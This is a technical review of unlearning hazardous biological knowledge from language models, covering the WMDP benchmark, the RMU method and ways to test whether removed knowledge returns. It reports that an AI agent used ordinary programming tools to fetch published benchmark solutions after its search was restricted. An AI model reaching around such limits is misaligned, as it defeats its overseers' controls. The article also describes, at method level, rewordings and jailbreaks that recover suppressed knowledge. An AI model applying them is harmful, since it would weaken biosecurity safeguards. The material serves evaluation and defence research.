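# Whether unlearned biological knowledge in AI models can be regained through prompting, scaffolding and internet access

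## What it means to remove hazardous biology from a language model

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web. It picks up a good deal of science this way, including knowledge of viruses that can help a laboratory design a vaccine but can also help someone who wants to do harm. Developers therefore try to limit the biology that a model will give out. They usually train it to refuse certain requests, but they can also try to remove the knowledge itself.

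Developers have two ways to make a language model ignorant of hazardous biology. Unlearning is further training or editing meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while leaving the rest intact. Data filtering removes documents on a topic before training, so that the model never learns it. Concern about hazardous knowledge has grown as models have become more capable. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction, and that OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as "high capability" in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

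Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but leaves its hazardous knowledge in place. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets around the refusal, then gives access to all of that knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) argues for removing the knowledge because a jailbroken model without it still cannot provide useful help. Removal also takes the knowledge away from honest users. A provider can relax refusals for a virologist it has vetted, but it cannot do the same for knowledge the model no longer has. The paper suggests serving the unlearned model to the public and keeping the base model, the same model before unlearning, for approved researchers.

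### The WMDP questions

Testing whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge requires asking it questions, but a public list of questions about building weapons would itself be hazardous. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is an attempt to avoid this problem. It is a public set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 in biology (WMDP-Bio), 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. It cost over $200,000 to develop. Random guessing would score about 25%.

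Academics and technical consultants wrote WMDP's questions. They began with threat models, which describe the stages of an attack and the knowledge each stage requires, and then wrote questions about things an attacker might need to know. They deliberately left out the dangerous material itself. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels: general textbook biology, which a model should keep; expert knowledge close to the hazard; and hazardous instructions, which nobody should publish. WMDP's questions come from the middle level and cover precursors, neighbours or components of the dangerous knowledge, on the premise that a model that loses this level will also lose much of the third. The writers also favoured offensive knowledge, since a model that forgot biosafety procedures would be worse for everybody.

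At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Specialists flagged any that looked sensitive, and the team removed those immediately. In biology and chemistry, two more experts then judged how sensitive each question was, and outside lawyers reviewed the set against US export controls.

This process removed 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish, which the team kept as a private set. If the public questions are a fair stand-in for more dangerous knowledge, scores on the two sets should move together. Li and colleagues tested this with Zephyr-7B, a small chat model with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that store what a model has learned). Before unlearning, Zephyr scored about the same on both sets. After unlearning, both scores were lower and still about equal.

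This result is encouraging and supports the claim that the public questions stand in for more sensitive ones, but it comes from one small model measured twice, and both sets were written through the same process. It does not show whether either set stands in for the ability to do harm.

In the standard WMDP test, the model is given a question with four options, and the scoring software takes as its answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates most probable as the next piece of text. The model writes no reasoning and uses no documents or tools, so this form of WMDP measures parametric knowledge, which is what a model can answer from its weights alone.

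### How RMU works

The same 2024 paper introduced an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations, which encode the information the model has computed about that token so far. Later layers depend on these activations. RMU is designed to corrupt them when the text is hazardous and leave them alone otherwise.

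The method uses a forget set of text that the model should lose and a retain set of text that it should keep. For biology, the forget set was the scientific papers that the experts had used to write the WMDP questions. RMU never trains on the questions themselves. Li and colleagues had collected general biology papers for the retain set, but RMU worked better when the retain text was quite unlike the forget text, apparently because training on similar text restores the lost knowledge. They therefore used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, though the scores show a drawback to this choice.

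Training starts from two copies of the model, one of them frozen for reference. The developer picks a layer, draws a random direction *u* of length one, and keeps that direction fixed throughout. The first part of the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the forget term:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \text{average over forget tokens } t \text{ of } \lVert h_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,u \rVert^2$$

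Here *h*<sub>new</sub>(*t*) stands for the activations of token *t* at the chosen layer in the copy under training, and *c* is a number that sets how far out the target lies. The term is small when every token of hazardous text lands near the same arbitrary point, *c* times *u*. The retain term uses the frozen copy:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \text{average over retain tokens } t \text{ of } \lVert h_{\text{new}}(t) - h_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert^2$$

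The retain term is small when ordinary text produces nearly the same activations as it did before unlearning. The full loss is the forget term plus α times the retain term, where α sets how heavily changes to those activations are penalized.

A simplified example with two activations per token, where a real model has thousands, shows how each term affects training. Let *u* be (0.6, 0.8) and *c* be 5, so that the target is (3, 4). A token from a forget paper starts at (1, −2). Its squared distance from the target is 4 + 36 = 40, and training moves it towards (3, 4) whatever the word is. Suppose a token from Wikipedia also starts at (1, −2) and the same training moves it to (1.1, −2). The squared drift is only 0.01, but with α at 1,200, the value used for Zephyr, it adds 12 to the loss. Training therefore favours changes that disrupt the activations for forget papers but barely alter those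 for Wikipedia.

Li and colleagues think this stops a model from answering mainly because it makes the activations so large. An earlier version of their method steered activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding, but their analysis found that the benefit came from increasing the activations' size, and a random direction worked just as well. Later layers seem unable to usefully process values so far outside their usual range.

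The edit is also quite small. RMU changes weights in only three neighbouring layers, the chosen one and the two before it.

### The scores in 2024, and the benchmark in 2026

Li and colleagues tested RMU on three open models and used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering several dozen school and university subjects, to check what other knowledge the models had lost. All figures are percentages of correct answers, before and after unlearning.

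| Model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU, college biology | MMLU, virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

RMU's scores in the first two columns were an advance on earlier methods. Of the three earlier methods that the team tried on Zephyr, the most effective lowered the WMDP-Bio score only to 43.8%, and all three lowered the general-knowledge score by 7 to 17 points. RMU brought WMDP-Bio close to guessing level and lowered general knowledge by only one or two points.

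The last column shows that, after unlearning, two of the three models did no better than chance on MMLU's virology questions, which are introductory and harmless. With Wikipedia as the retain set, nothing in RMU's training distinguished hazardous virology from ordinary virology. The lower virology scores barely change the overall MMLU score because virology is a small part of the exam.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) addresses this gap by adding 100 safe biology questions on subjects that border the hazardous ones. Zephyr's score on them fell from 98% to 47% after RMU, while its MMLU score fell by only about one point. On Llama-3-8B, the score on the new questions fell from 100% to 26% and the MMLU score from 60% to 40%, so the small side effects reported in 2024 do not hold for every model. GPT-5.2 wrote the new questions, and a human expert checked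 the corresponding cybersecurity set but not the biology set. Still, the base models answered nearly all the biology questions correctly, so a few bad questions are unlikely to explain such large falls.

The strongest model in the 2024 comparison was GPT-4, which scored 82.2% on WMDP-Bio and has long been surpassed. In 2026 researchers still use the benchmark as a standard test for new unlearning methods, often on the same small model, Zephyr. Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, tuned four methods until each brought Zephyr to between 26% and 27% on WMDP-Bio, and then compared the resulting MMLU accuracy, which ranged from 41% to 54%, against 58% for the base model. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses the WMDP papers as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain set, and includes RMU as a baseline. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) also starts from Zephyr and combines the biology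 and cybersecurity scores into a single number.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) used WMDP-Bio as a multiple-choice test and also had the model answer the questions in its own words. Three other language models judged whether each written answer contained anything operationally hazardous. Written answers are closer to how a person would use a chatbot, but they make the result depend on the judges.

A score near 25% has thus become routine. What it says about the model's weights is much less settled.

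### Suppressed, erased or never learned

Suppose a developer tries to make a model unlearn the year the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded, 1948, and the model then does no better than chance at choosing between 1948 and 1949. The knowledge may be suppressed, meaning that the year is still in the weights but something blocks access to it. Or it may be erased, meaning that the weights no longer hold any trace of it. A model that never learned the year, because its training text didn't include it, would behave the same way.

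Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, from which the WHO example comes, give erasure an exact meaning. Let *Y* be the correct answer, θ the weights after ordinary training, and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone if and only if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In plainer terms, imagine a world in which the WHO dates from 1949. A developer there trains a model on that world's text and applies the same unlearning. If nothing in the resulting weights could tell an inspector which world the model came from, the fact is erased. If the inspector could tell, the year is still in there, however reliably the model gets the question wrong. The definition covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess, and for good reason: anybody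 with a rough sense of history knows that the WHO is not a million years old.

Developers can more easily argue that a model lacks hazardous knowledge if they filtered its training data than if they used unlearning. Filtering lets them identify documents the model never trained on, although a filter can miss some hazardous ones. After unlearning, they have to show that the model has completely lost knowledge it once had.

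The 2024 paper gives mixed evidence on which of these RMU achieves. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance on the unlearned models. An automated attack jailbroke the base Yi-34B in under 50 steps but still produced gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500, though the team tried it on only one prompt from each field. They took the probe result as a sign that RMU does more than hide knowledge superficially, but conceded that a method which edits three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

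The concession seems more likely to be right. Probes read a model's activations, which RMU trains the model to scramble, so a probe should find nothing even if the untouched layers still contain the knowledge. Deeb and Roger similarly note that probes fail on RMU models, although jailbreaks have extracted knowledge from them. Further training has also often restored unlearned knowledge. In Deeb and Roger's tests on facts from ordinary training, it recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy, which suggests that the unlearning methods had mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

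Definitions of removal differ. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, counts knowledge as erased when nothing a user can do at the time of use, such as entering a prompt or a password, brings it back. By this definition RMU erases knowledge, though Dingeto accepts that further training may undo the erasure. The evidence comes from a tool that uses a model's activations to identify which of the offered answers the model recognises as correct. In models made to hide what they know, the tool still found the right answer 85% to 93% of the time. After RMU, it did no better than on questions the model had never been able to answer. The tool is useful for distinguishing a model that conceals an answer from one that cannot answer, but it relies on activations, so the objection to probes also applies to it.

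Diamant and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the model has only suppressed the information if any method can recover it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a category between suppressed outputs and true forgetting, for knowledge that is weakened inside the model but still there. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues mathematically that a model can stop producing output about a subject while its hidden activations still carry it, because different parts of the network govern outputs and activations. That argument probably applies most to methods that train on outputs alone, and less to RMU, which interferes with the hidden activations directly.

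The choice of definition matters, though some of the disagreement is over words. Under Dingeto's test, a model's knowledge can be reclassified from erased to suppressed because somebody has found a new prompt. Deeb and Roger's definition does not depend on which prompts have been found, but nobody can check it directly, so researchers have to infer erasure from their failure to recover the knowledge.

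### Reasoning, documents and tools

The standard WMDP test is narrow because it asks the model a single question and takes a single letter as the answer. People who use language models can give them more than this, including further prompts, scaffolding and internet access.

Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. A model that has truly lost the year the WHO was founded may still know that the WHO is part of the United Nations and that the United Nations was founded in 1945. It can then use chain of thought to choose 1948 from the options 1919, 1948, 1969 and 1994.

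Retrieval means finding documents and placing them in the model's input. It can supply a fact that was never in the model's weights, and O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data use hazardous information provided this way. Agent scaffolding is software that lets a model plan, call tools such as web search, read the results and continue, so the model can search for documents itself.

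An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, modify and connect to tools. The company that runs a closed model can monitor its traffic and decide which tools to attach, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model makes those decisions themselves, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Any of these may raise an unlearned model's score on the forget set. Recovery means any such rise under a changed prompt or with tools, whatever its cause. The definition leaves the cause open because the benchmark gives a model the same point for answering "1948" after unlearning whether it had the year in its weights all along, worked it out from the age of the United Nations, or read it on a web page.

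## How to test whether removed knowledge has come back

Suppose an unlearned model scores 30% on WMDP-Bio without tools and 72% with a search tool. Four things could explain the rise. The model may recall knowledge that was still in its weights, read the answer in text from the tool, deduce it from knowledge that the developer meant it to keep, or guess better among the four options. Only recall would show that unlearning had left the knowledge in place, so a researcher testing the method has to rule out the other three. For somebody worried about misuse, the more practical question is whether the removal still makes any difference once the model has tools.

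### Separating the four causes

The best control for recall is a model that never saw the material. If a new prompt raises the unlearned model's score but not the control's, the extra points probably come from something left in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues have released suitable models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same amount of text, some with the documents their filter removes and some without. A researcher can apply unlearning to the unfiltered model and use a filtered one as the control. This control is imperfect because filters miss some documents.

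To test whether a model is reading the answer from a document rather than recalling it, a researcher can swap the useful document for an irrelevant one of about the same length. If a page about volcanoes helps a model give the year the WHO was founded, the page must have helped in some way other than supplying the date. A page with a false date is a sharper test, because a model that relies on the page will repeat the false date, while a model that recalls the fact may still give the correct year, 1948.

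Testers can also rule out recall by asking about facts that are newer than the model. The benchmark *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) uses facts from the last 90 days to test whether search agents are searching or only verifying what they already know. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that every model tested scored below 2% on it without tools. With tools, the same models scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, an older benchmark of the same type, although human testers found the two about equally hard. So a good part of the BrowseComp score had come from memory, even though that benchmark was designed to measure search.

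Deduction is the hardest of the four to isolate. One way to estimate how far deduction and guessing can go is to test a model that never saw the hazardous papers but still knows general biology, and let it reason in writing. Another way is to ask only for facts that nobody could work out, such as whether something happened in 1948 or 1949. Some WMDP-Bio questions instead ask for a reason or a mechanism, which a good student could partly work out from a textbook.

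The simplest control for guessing is to show the model the answer options without the question. Any score above the 25% expected by chance must then come from the options. Guessing may have raised scores in one of O'Brien and colleagues' failed experiments. They had a language model rewrite the WMDP papers with false biology and trained filtered models on the result, expecting scores to fall further, but scores often rose. False papers shouldn't teach a model correct facts, and the team suspects that the text's biological style made the models better at exploiting cues in the questions.

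### The four-cell design

To calculate a single number for how much of the removal survives, a researcher needs at least four scores on the same questions: the base model's and the unlearned model's, each with and without tools. The scores in this table are invented.

| Invented scores, % | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65 | 80 | 15 |
| Unlearned model | 30 | 72 | 42 |
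| Gap between them | 35 | 8 | |

Write *B* for the base model's score and *U* for the unlearned model's. Three quantities follow:

$$\text{raw gain} = U_{\text{tools}} - U_{\text{alone}}$$

$$\text{remaining gap} = B_{\text{tools}} - U_{\text{tools}}$$

$$\text{share of gap closed} = 1 - \frac{B_{\text{tools}} - U_{\text{tools}}}{B_{\text{alone}} - U_{\text{alone}}}$$

In the example, the raw gain of 42 points overstates how much knowledge came back, because the base model gained 15 points from the same tools and had nothing to recover. The gap between the two models shrinks from 35 points to 8, so the share closed is 1 − 8/35, or 77%. The same formulas work for any other change, such as a reworded prompt, if "with tools" becomes "with the new prompt".

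Random guessing gives a score of 25%, so some researchers rescale their scores to make guessing count as zero. This multiplies both gaps by the same factor, so the share stays at 77%.

However, part of the gap closes automatically. Suppose the tools correct the same fraction *f* of each model's mistakes. The unlearned model makes more mistakes, so it gains more points, and the gap shrinks by the same fraction *f*. In the invented example, the tools fixed 15 of the base model's 35 points of error, or 43%, so 43% of the gap would have closed this way. The total share closed was 77%, so the other 34 percentage points need another explanation.

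We also can't tell from the share why the score rose. If a filtered model went from 30% to 70% with the same tools, recall could explain very little of the unlearned model's 42-point gain, because the filtered model has no hazardous knowledge to recall and still finishes only two points lower. If the filtered model stayed at 30%, the same 77% would be strong evidence of knowledge left in the weights. A careful test therefore adds the filtered model's scores with and without tools, for six cells in total. The other four are the minimum, and a paper that reports only the unlearned model's two scores can't support much of a conclusion.

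### Wrong formats and damaged models

The design works only if the scores are accurate. A common problem is that the scoring program expects a letter, but an unlearned model that has to write its answer may produce a paragraph, a refusal or gibberish. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) gave every such answer 25%, the score for guessing. This is reasonable, but it can hide knowledge. For example, if a model answers half of the questions with a letter and gets 60% of those right, its overall score is half of 60 plus half of 25, or 42.5%. A new prompt that only gets it to answer with a letter every time could raise that to 60% without adding any knowledge of biology.

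A model that answers in the wrong format can be scored from the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters instead of from what it writes, as the standard WMDP test does. Jang and colleagues computed both scores and found them highly correlated, although format failures were common with RMU, one of the methods they tested. It is best to report both scores and the share of answers in the right format, because letter probabilities always yield an answer, even from a model that can no longer write a sensible sentence.

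O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether a filtered model might do badly because it has seen fewer multiple-choice questions. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 extra multiple-choice documents, after removing any that might teach the hazardous biology. The unfiltered model's score rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered model's from 33.9% to 35.8%. In the four-cell design, this is a raw gain of about two points that closed none of the gap between the models. This is fairly good evidence that the filtered model lacked knowledge of the biology and was not just unfamiliar with the format.

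An unlearning method that ruins a model's general abilities can look better than it is, because it will also lower the WMDP-Bio score and no prompt will bring the score back. Jang and colleagues checked for this with tinyMMLU, a shortened version of MMLU. Four of the eight methods they tested resisted every reworded prompt but also lowered the tinyMMLU score, so part of their apparent robustness may be a loss of general ability.

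Damage to general ability can distort a tool test in either direction. A damaged agent may fail to write a sensible query or to follow what it reads, so its low score is weak evidence of missing biology. If the change being tested repairs general ability, the WMDP-Bio score will rise along with scores in other subjects. Running a general exam in all four cells reveals both problems. The exam should include harmless questions close to the hazardous topics, since Diamant and colleagues found large losses there that barely showed up in MMLU scores.

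### Options that give the answer away

Models can guess some WMDP-Bio answers from the options alone, and this weakness affects every score in the table. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 46% right. They also showed three large language models the options without the questions, and the models scored 50%, 51% and 55%. One model had a reported knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before WMDP came out, so it probably hadn't memorised the benchmark.

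A model's score could rise from 25% to nearly 50% without the model regaining any biological knowledge, simply by its learning that the right answers tend to be long. A new prompt might well cause this, especially one that includes solved examples.

O'Brien and colleagues made two substitutes. For the first, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the removed and remaining questions for one unfiltered model and two models trained on filtered data.

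| Model | All 1,273 | 405 removed questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

The filtered models get about half of the removed questions right, twice the rate expected from guessing, even though they weren't trained on the subject. On the remaining questions, their accuracy is much closer to chance.

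However, this cleaning seems to have removed some real tests of knowledge along with the giveaways. The unfiltered model beats the strongly filtered one by 24 points on the removed questions and by less than 9 on the rest. If the removed questions tested only the ability to spot a long answer, the two models should have scored about equally on them. A model can also answer without seeing the question because it knows which of the four statements is true. It seems sensible to report results for both sets.

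The other substitute is cloze scoring, or fill-in scoring, where the model never sees the options side by side. The researcher gives it the question alone and measures how probable it finds each of the four answers as a continuation. Long answers would lose automatically, since every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so the score is an average over the answer's *n* tokens:

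$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(a_i \mid \text{question}, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Say one answer is a single token with probability 0.3, and another is two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. Without the length correction, the first answer scores higher, because the second has a total probability of 0.2. With the correction, which averages log-probability over tokens, the second scores higher, at −0.80 against −1.20.

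Cloze scoring works for 1,076 of the questions. The other 197 make no sense without the options, for instance because one option is "all of the above". On the cloze set, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered models scored between 24% and 27%, about what guessing would give. Cloze scoring can also expose a false recovery. When O'Brien and colleagues tampered directly with the activations of filtered models, only the multiple-choice scores rose. They suspect that the tampering had taught the models a general trick for multiple-choice questions.

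Even competent models get low cloze scores. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary open-weight model, scores 72% on the full multiple-choice set but 46% on the cloze test. Cloze testing also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide for closed models. It works well enough when the model is given documents, since the text can go before the question, but it is awkward for an agent that ends its search by writing an answer in its own words.

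### Answers found online during the test

An agent tested with internet access may find a WMDP-Bio question and its answer on the same page, because the benchmark is public. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination* and measured it on three general benchmarks. Perplexity's search agents retrieved copies of the test with answers from the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face for between 1% and 4% of the questions. When the team blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%.

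Leaks can be far more common than that. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three grades of leak: a search returns links to a site that hosts the benchmark, a page contains the question's wording but not the answer, or a page contains both. They tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent whose every step they could inspect, on medical benchmarks. The table counts only questions for which the agent retrieved the answer.

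| Benchmark | Questions with a leaked answer | Score without search, % | Score with search, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 34 of 1,273 (2.7%) | 89.0 | 91.3 |
| MedMCQA | 507 of 2,089 (24%) | 72.5 | 87.3 |
| MedXpertQA | 23 of 2,450 (0.9%) | 28.5 | 40.6 |

MedMCQA's questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, which many revision websites copy. The agent got about 95% of the leaked questions right, against about 85% of the others. Assuming it would have scored the same on both groups without the leaks, they account for only about 2.5 of the 15 points that search added. On MedXpertQA, leaks can account for less than one of the 12 points added.

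Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4%, from a set of 149 very hard questions. That estimate looks unreliable, because the agent found a leaked answer for only three of the questions, which could add two points at most. The 4% appears to come from comparing the full set with the 77 questions where no suspicious link turned up, and those questions may have been harder.

The effect of a leak also depends on what the model already knows. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored only two points higher with search (99%) than without (97%) because it had almost no room to improve. An unlearned model starts from a lower score, so the same leaks would help it much more than its base model. As in the four-cell design, if leaks give both models the answers to a random quarter of the questions,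 the gap between them shrinks by a quarter, even though neither has recovered or learned any biology.

What counts as a leak is partly a matter of judgement. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the term "solution contamination" for information that would not be available in the realistic setting a test imitates. This clearly covers an answer key, but not the scientific paper behind a WMDP question, because a real user could find that too. Wang and colleagues define leakage differently. One agent in their study, Valyu, seemed to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed and found no leaked MedQA answers, but on a benchmark whose questions come from PubMed articles, they counted leakage for 78% of the questions. The WMDP-Bio questions also come from papers, so the choice of definition could completely change the result on that benchmark.

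Blocking Hugging Face removes the most obvious source of test questions but leaves revision sites, forums and papers that print samples. Han and colleagues also limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores dropped on two of the three benchmarks but stayed well above the scores without search, so a lot of the useful material was older than the benchmarks. For WMDP-Bio, the cutoff would be early 2024. A date cutoff is a good control, but search engines often have incomplete dates, and it also excludes newer research that a real user could read.

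Blocking an agent's search tool is not enough if the agent can reach the internet in other ways. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had used ordinary programming tools to fetch published solutions. CAISI had a language model search its agents' logs for such cases and then checked the results by hand, and it warns that it may have missed others.

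Researchers can search logs automatically in several ways. *Agent2World* (2025) looked for any run of ten tokens shared between the retrieved text and the correct solution, and found none in 50 tasks. That works for long solutions such as computer code, but a multiple-choice answer may be shorter than ten tokens. For such answers, it is safer to search for the question's wording and then have a model or a person check whether the answer is there too. Wang and colleagues' detector caught 83% of the leaks that human readers had found on one benchmark, with no false alarms.

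The cleanest solution is to have all four cells search the same fixed collection of documents, which contains the scientific literature but no copies of the test. A fixed collection also prevents earlier searches from changing what later models find. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* describes a contamination route that arises only when agents' searches interact with shared web infrastructure, so on the live web the last model tested may not search quite the same web as the first.

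### How large a difference has to be

Even a perfectly clean test has sampling error, because 1,273 questions are only a sample of what somebody might ask. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 1,273 questions, the standard error is about 1.2 points at a score of 25% and 1.4 points at 50%. A model that only guesses will usually score between about 22.6% and 27.4%, which is within two standard errors of 25%. With a sample of 100 questions, which may be all a researcher can afford if the agent is expensive to run, the standard error at 50% is 5 points.

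Comparing two scores as though they came from separate exams wastes information, because both models answered the same questions. A paired comparison looks only at the questions where the result changed. If *b* questions went from wrong to right and *c* went from right to wrong, then

$$\text{gain} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose a new prompt raises an unlearned model's score from 30% to 33%, with 60 questions newly right and 22 newly wrong (these numbers are invented too). If the two runs are treated as separate exams, the 3-point gain has a standard error of 1.8 points and could easily be luck. Pairing the answers by question reduces the standard error to 0.7 points, less than a quarter of the gain. Pairing helps because most answers stayed the same. If the model were guessing afresh each time, about 240 questions would change in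 each direction and pairing would not reduce the standard error. Large and nearly equal values of *b* and *c* therefore suggest that the model is only changing its guesses.

The share of the gap closed is less certain than the scores used to calculate it. In the invented four-cell example, where the original gap was 35 points, the 77% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points if the four scores are independent. On O'Brien and colleagues' 868 cleaned questions, the unfiltered and strongly filtered models are less than 9 points apart, so the standard error of the share would be over 25 percentage points. With a gap that small, it makes more sense to report the remaining gap in points.

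None of these formulas corrects for trying many prompts and reporting the best score. If a model guesses at random under ten prompts, its best score will be about 27% on average, even though its true score is 25% under each. Choosing the prompt on one half of the questions and scoring the model with that prompt on the other half removes this bias.

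## Examples and reworded questions

The easiest way to test an unlearned model is to change the prompt. A tester can rephrase the question, translate it or put a few solved questions before it. None of these changes gives the model the answer, so if its score rises a lot, the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

This follows from Deeb and Roger's definition of erasure. Let *Y* be the correct answer and *U*(θ) the unlearned weights, and suppose that nothing in the prompt depends on *Y*. The model computes its reply from the weights and the prompt, and a calculation can't produce information about *Y* that its inputs lack:

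$$I(\text{reply};\,Y) \le I(U(\theta);\,Y)$$

If the fact is gone, the right-hand side is zero and no wording of the question can make the model do better than guessing. The argument also covers solved examples, as long as they concern other facts.

Failing to recover a fact through prompting is weaker evidence that it was erased than a large gain is that it was only suppressed, because the testers may not have found the right prompt. In an invented example, a tester starts out thinking that suppression and erasure are equally likely. A batch of prompts would produce a large gain 40% of the time if the method had only suppressed the knowledge, and 2% of the time, through some fault in the test, if it had erased it. A large gain then raises the probability of suppression from 50% to 95%, but the absence of one lowers it only to 38%. In practice, nobody knows the 40% figure, because nobody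 knows what fraction of the prompts that would work are in a given batch.

Small gains are poor evidence either way, since better formatting or better guessing can produce them.

### Eight methods under rewording

Jang and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, on eight unlearning methods and three families of small models (Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3). They used Claude 3.5 Haiku to reword the WMDP-Bio questions. Some versions were conversations, poems or translations. Others replaced the technical terms with plain words or variables, or put irrelevant text before the question. The team also tried giving the models five worked examples, taken from WMDP-Bio questions that were not in the test. They scored the models' written answers and the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters, and trained probes on the models' activations.

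The base Zephyr model scored 66.5%, which fell to about 30% after Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), one of the eight methods. Most rewordings left the lower score roughly unchanged, two raised it to about 40%, and one raised it to 57.3%. That last rewording closes 75% of the gap between the two models if it doesn't affect the base model's score, and more if it lowers that score.

Better formatting can't explain this, because the ELM model already gave a valid letter 94% of the time under the original wording. Better guessing also seems unlikely, since the prompt contained no solved questions that could have taught the model to favour long options. Once the team reworded the prompt, they could also use probes to read the right answers from the model's activations, so failing to find answers with a probe under one wording does not prove erasure either. The same rewording worked on ELM versions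 of all three model families, which reached 47% to 59%.

Scores for the other methods barely changed. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored by letter probabilities. The last column gives the general-knowledge score from tinyMMLU.

| Method | WMDP-Bio, original wording, % | WMDP-Bio, best of ten rewordings, % | tinyMMLU, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) | 32.5 | 54.7 | 58 |
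| PullBack & proJect (PB&J) | 32.3 | 35.2 | 61 |
| Representation Rerouting (RR) | 32.4 | 32.7 | 59 |
| RMU | 27.3 | 29.9 | 53 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 30.0 | 31.7 | 50 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 27.1 | 31.0 | 50 |
| Gradient Difference (GradDiff) | 27.4 | 28.8 | 46 |
| Representation Noising (RepNoise) | 25.3 | 26.8 | 37 |

Seven of the eight gained four points or less, and part of that gain is luck, because the table shows the best of ten tries. The worked examples did not restore the knowledge either, in tests that focused on RMU and ELM.

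The evidence that ELM suppresses knowledge is about as strong as a prompting test can provide, but it took one particular rewording to find it. Without that rewording, the tests would have shown only a modest weakness, and the translations alone would have shown none.

### RMU's missing answers

RMU's scores are harder to interpret because the model often fails to answer in the required format. When Jang and colleagues had the RMU version of Zephyr write out its answers, only about 40% were a single valid letter. Those were right about 40% of the time, clearly better than guessing.

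For the questions where the model wrote something other than a letter, Jang and colleagues looked at which of the four letters it rated most probable. That letter was right 25.2% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. The invalid answers therefore give no reason to think the model knows more than its overall score of 30% suggests. Jang and colleagues say that the 40% lends support to the idea that unlearning mainly suppresses outputs, but this result weakens that interpretation.

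The 40% score is also less impressive than it looks, since always choosing the longest option would score higher. Perhaps RMU disrupts the model less on some questions, where it can still answer with a letter, use cues in the options and possibly recall a little.

Rewording the questions affected how often the RMU model gave a valid answer much more than it affected accuracy. Across 19 reworded versions, the share of valid answers ranged from 23% to 52%, while accuracy measured from letter probabilities stayed between 27% and 33%. A tester who counted invalid answers as wrong would have seen the score vary with the share of valid answers and might have mistaken this for changes in the model's knowledge.

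### The earlier black-box tests

The idea for many of these rewordings came from *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024), which did count invalid answers as wrong. Using Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Doshi and Stickland tested RMU and an older method, LLMU, which trains a model to predict the forget set badly. Their prompts included various rewordings and five solved questions from an MMLU subject, often one far from biology. They reported increases in accuracy of more than tenfold.

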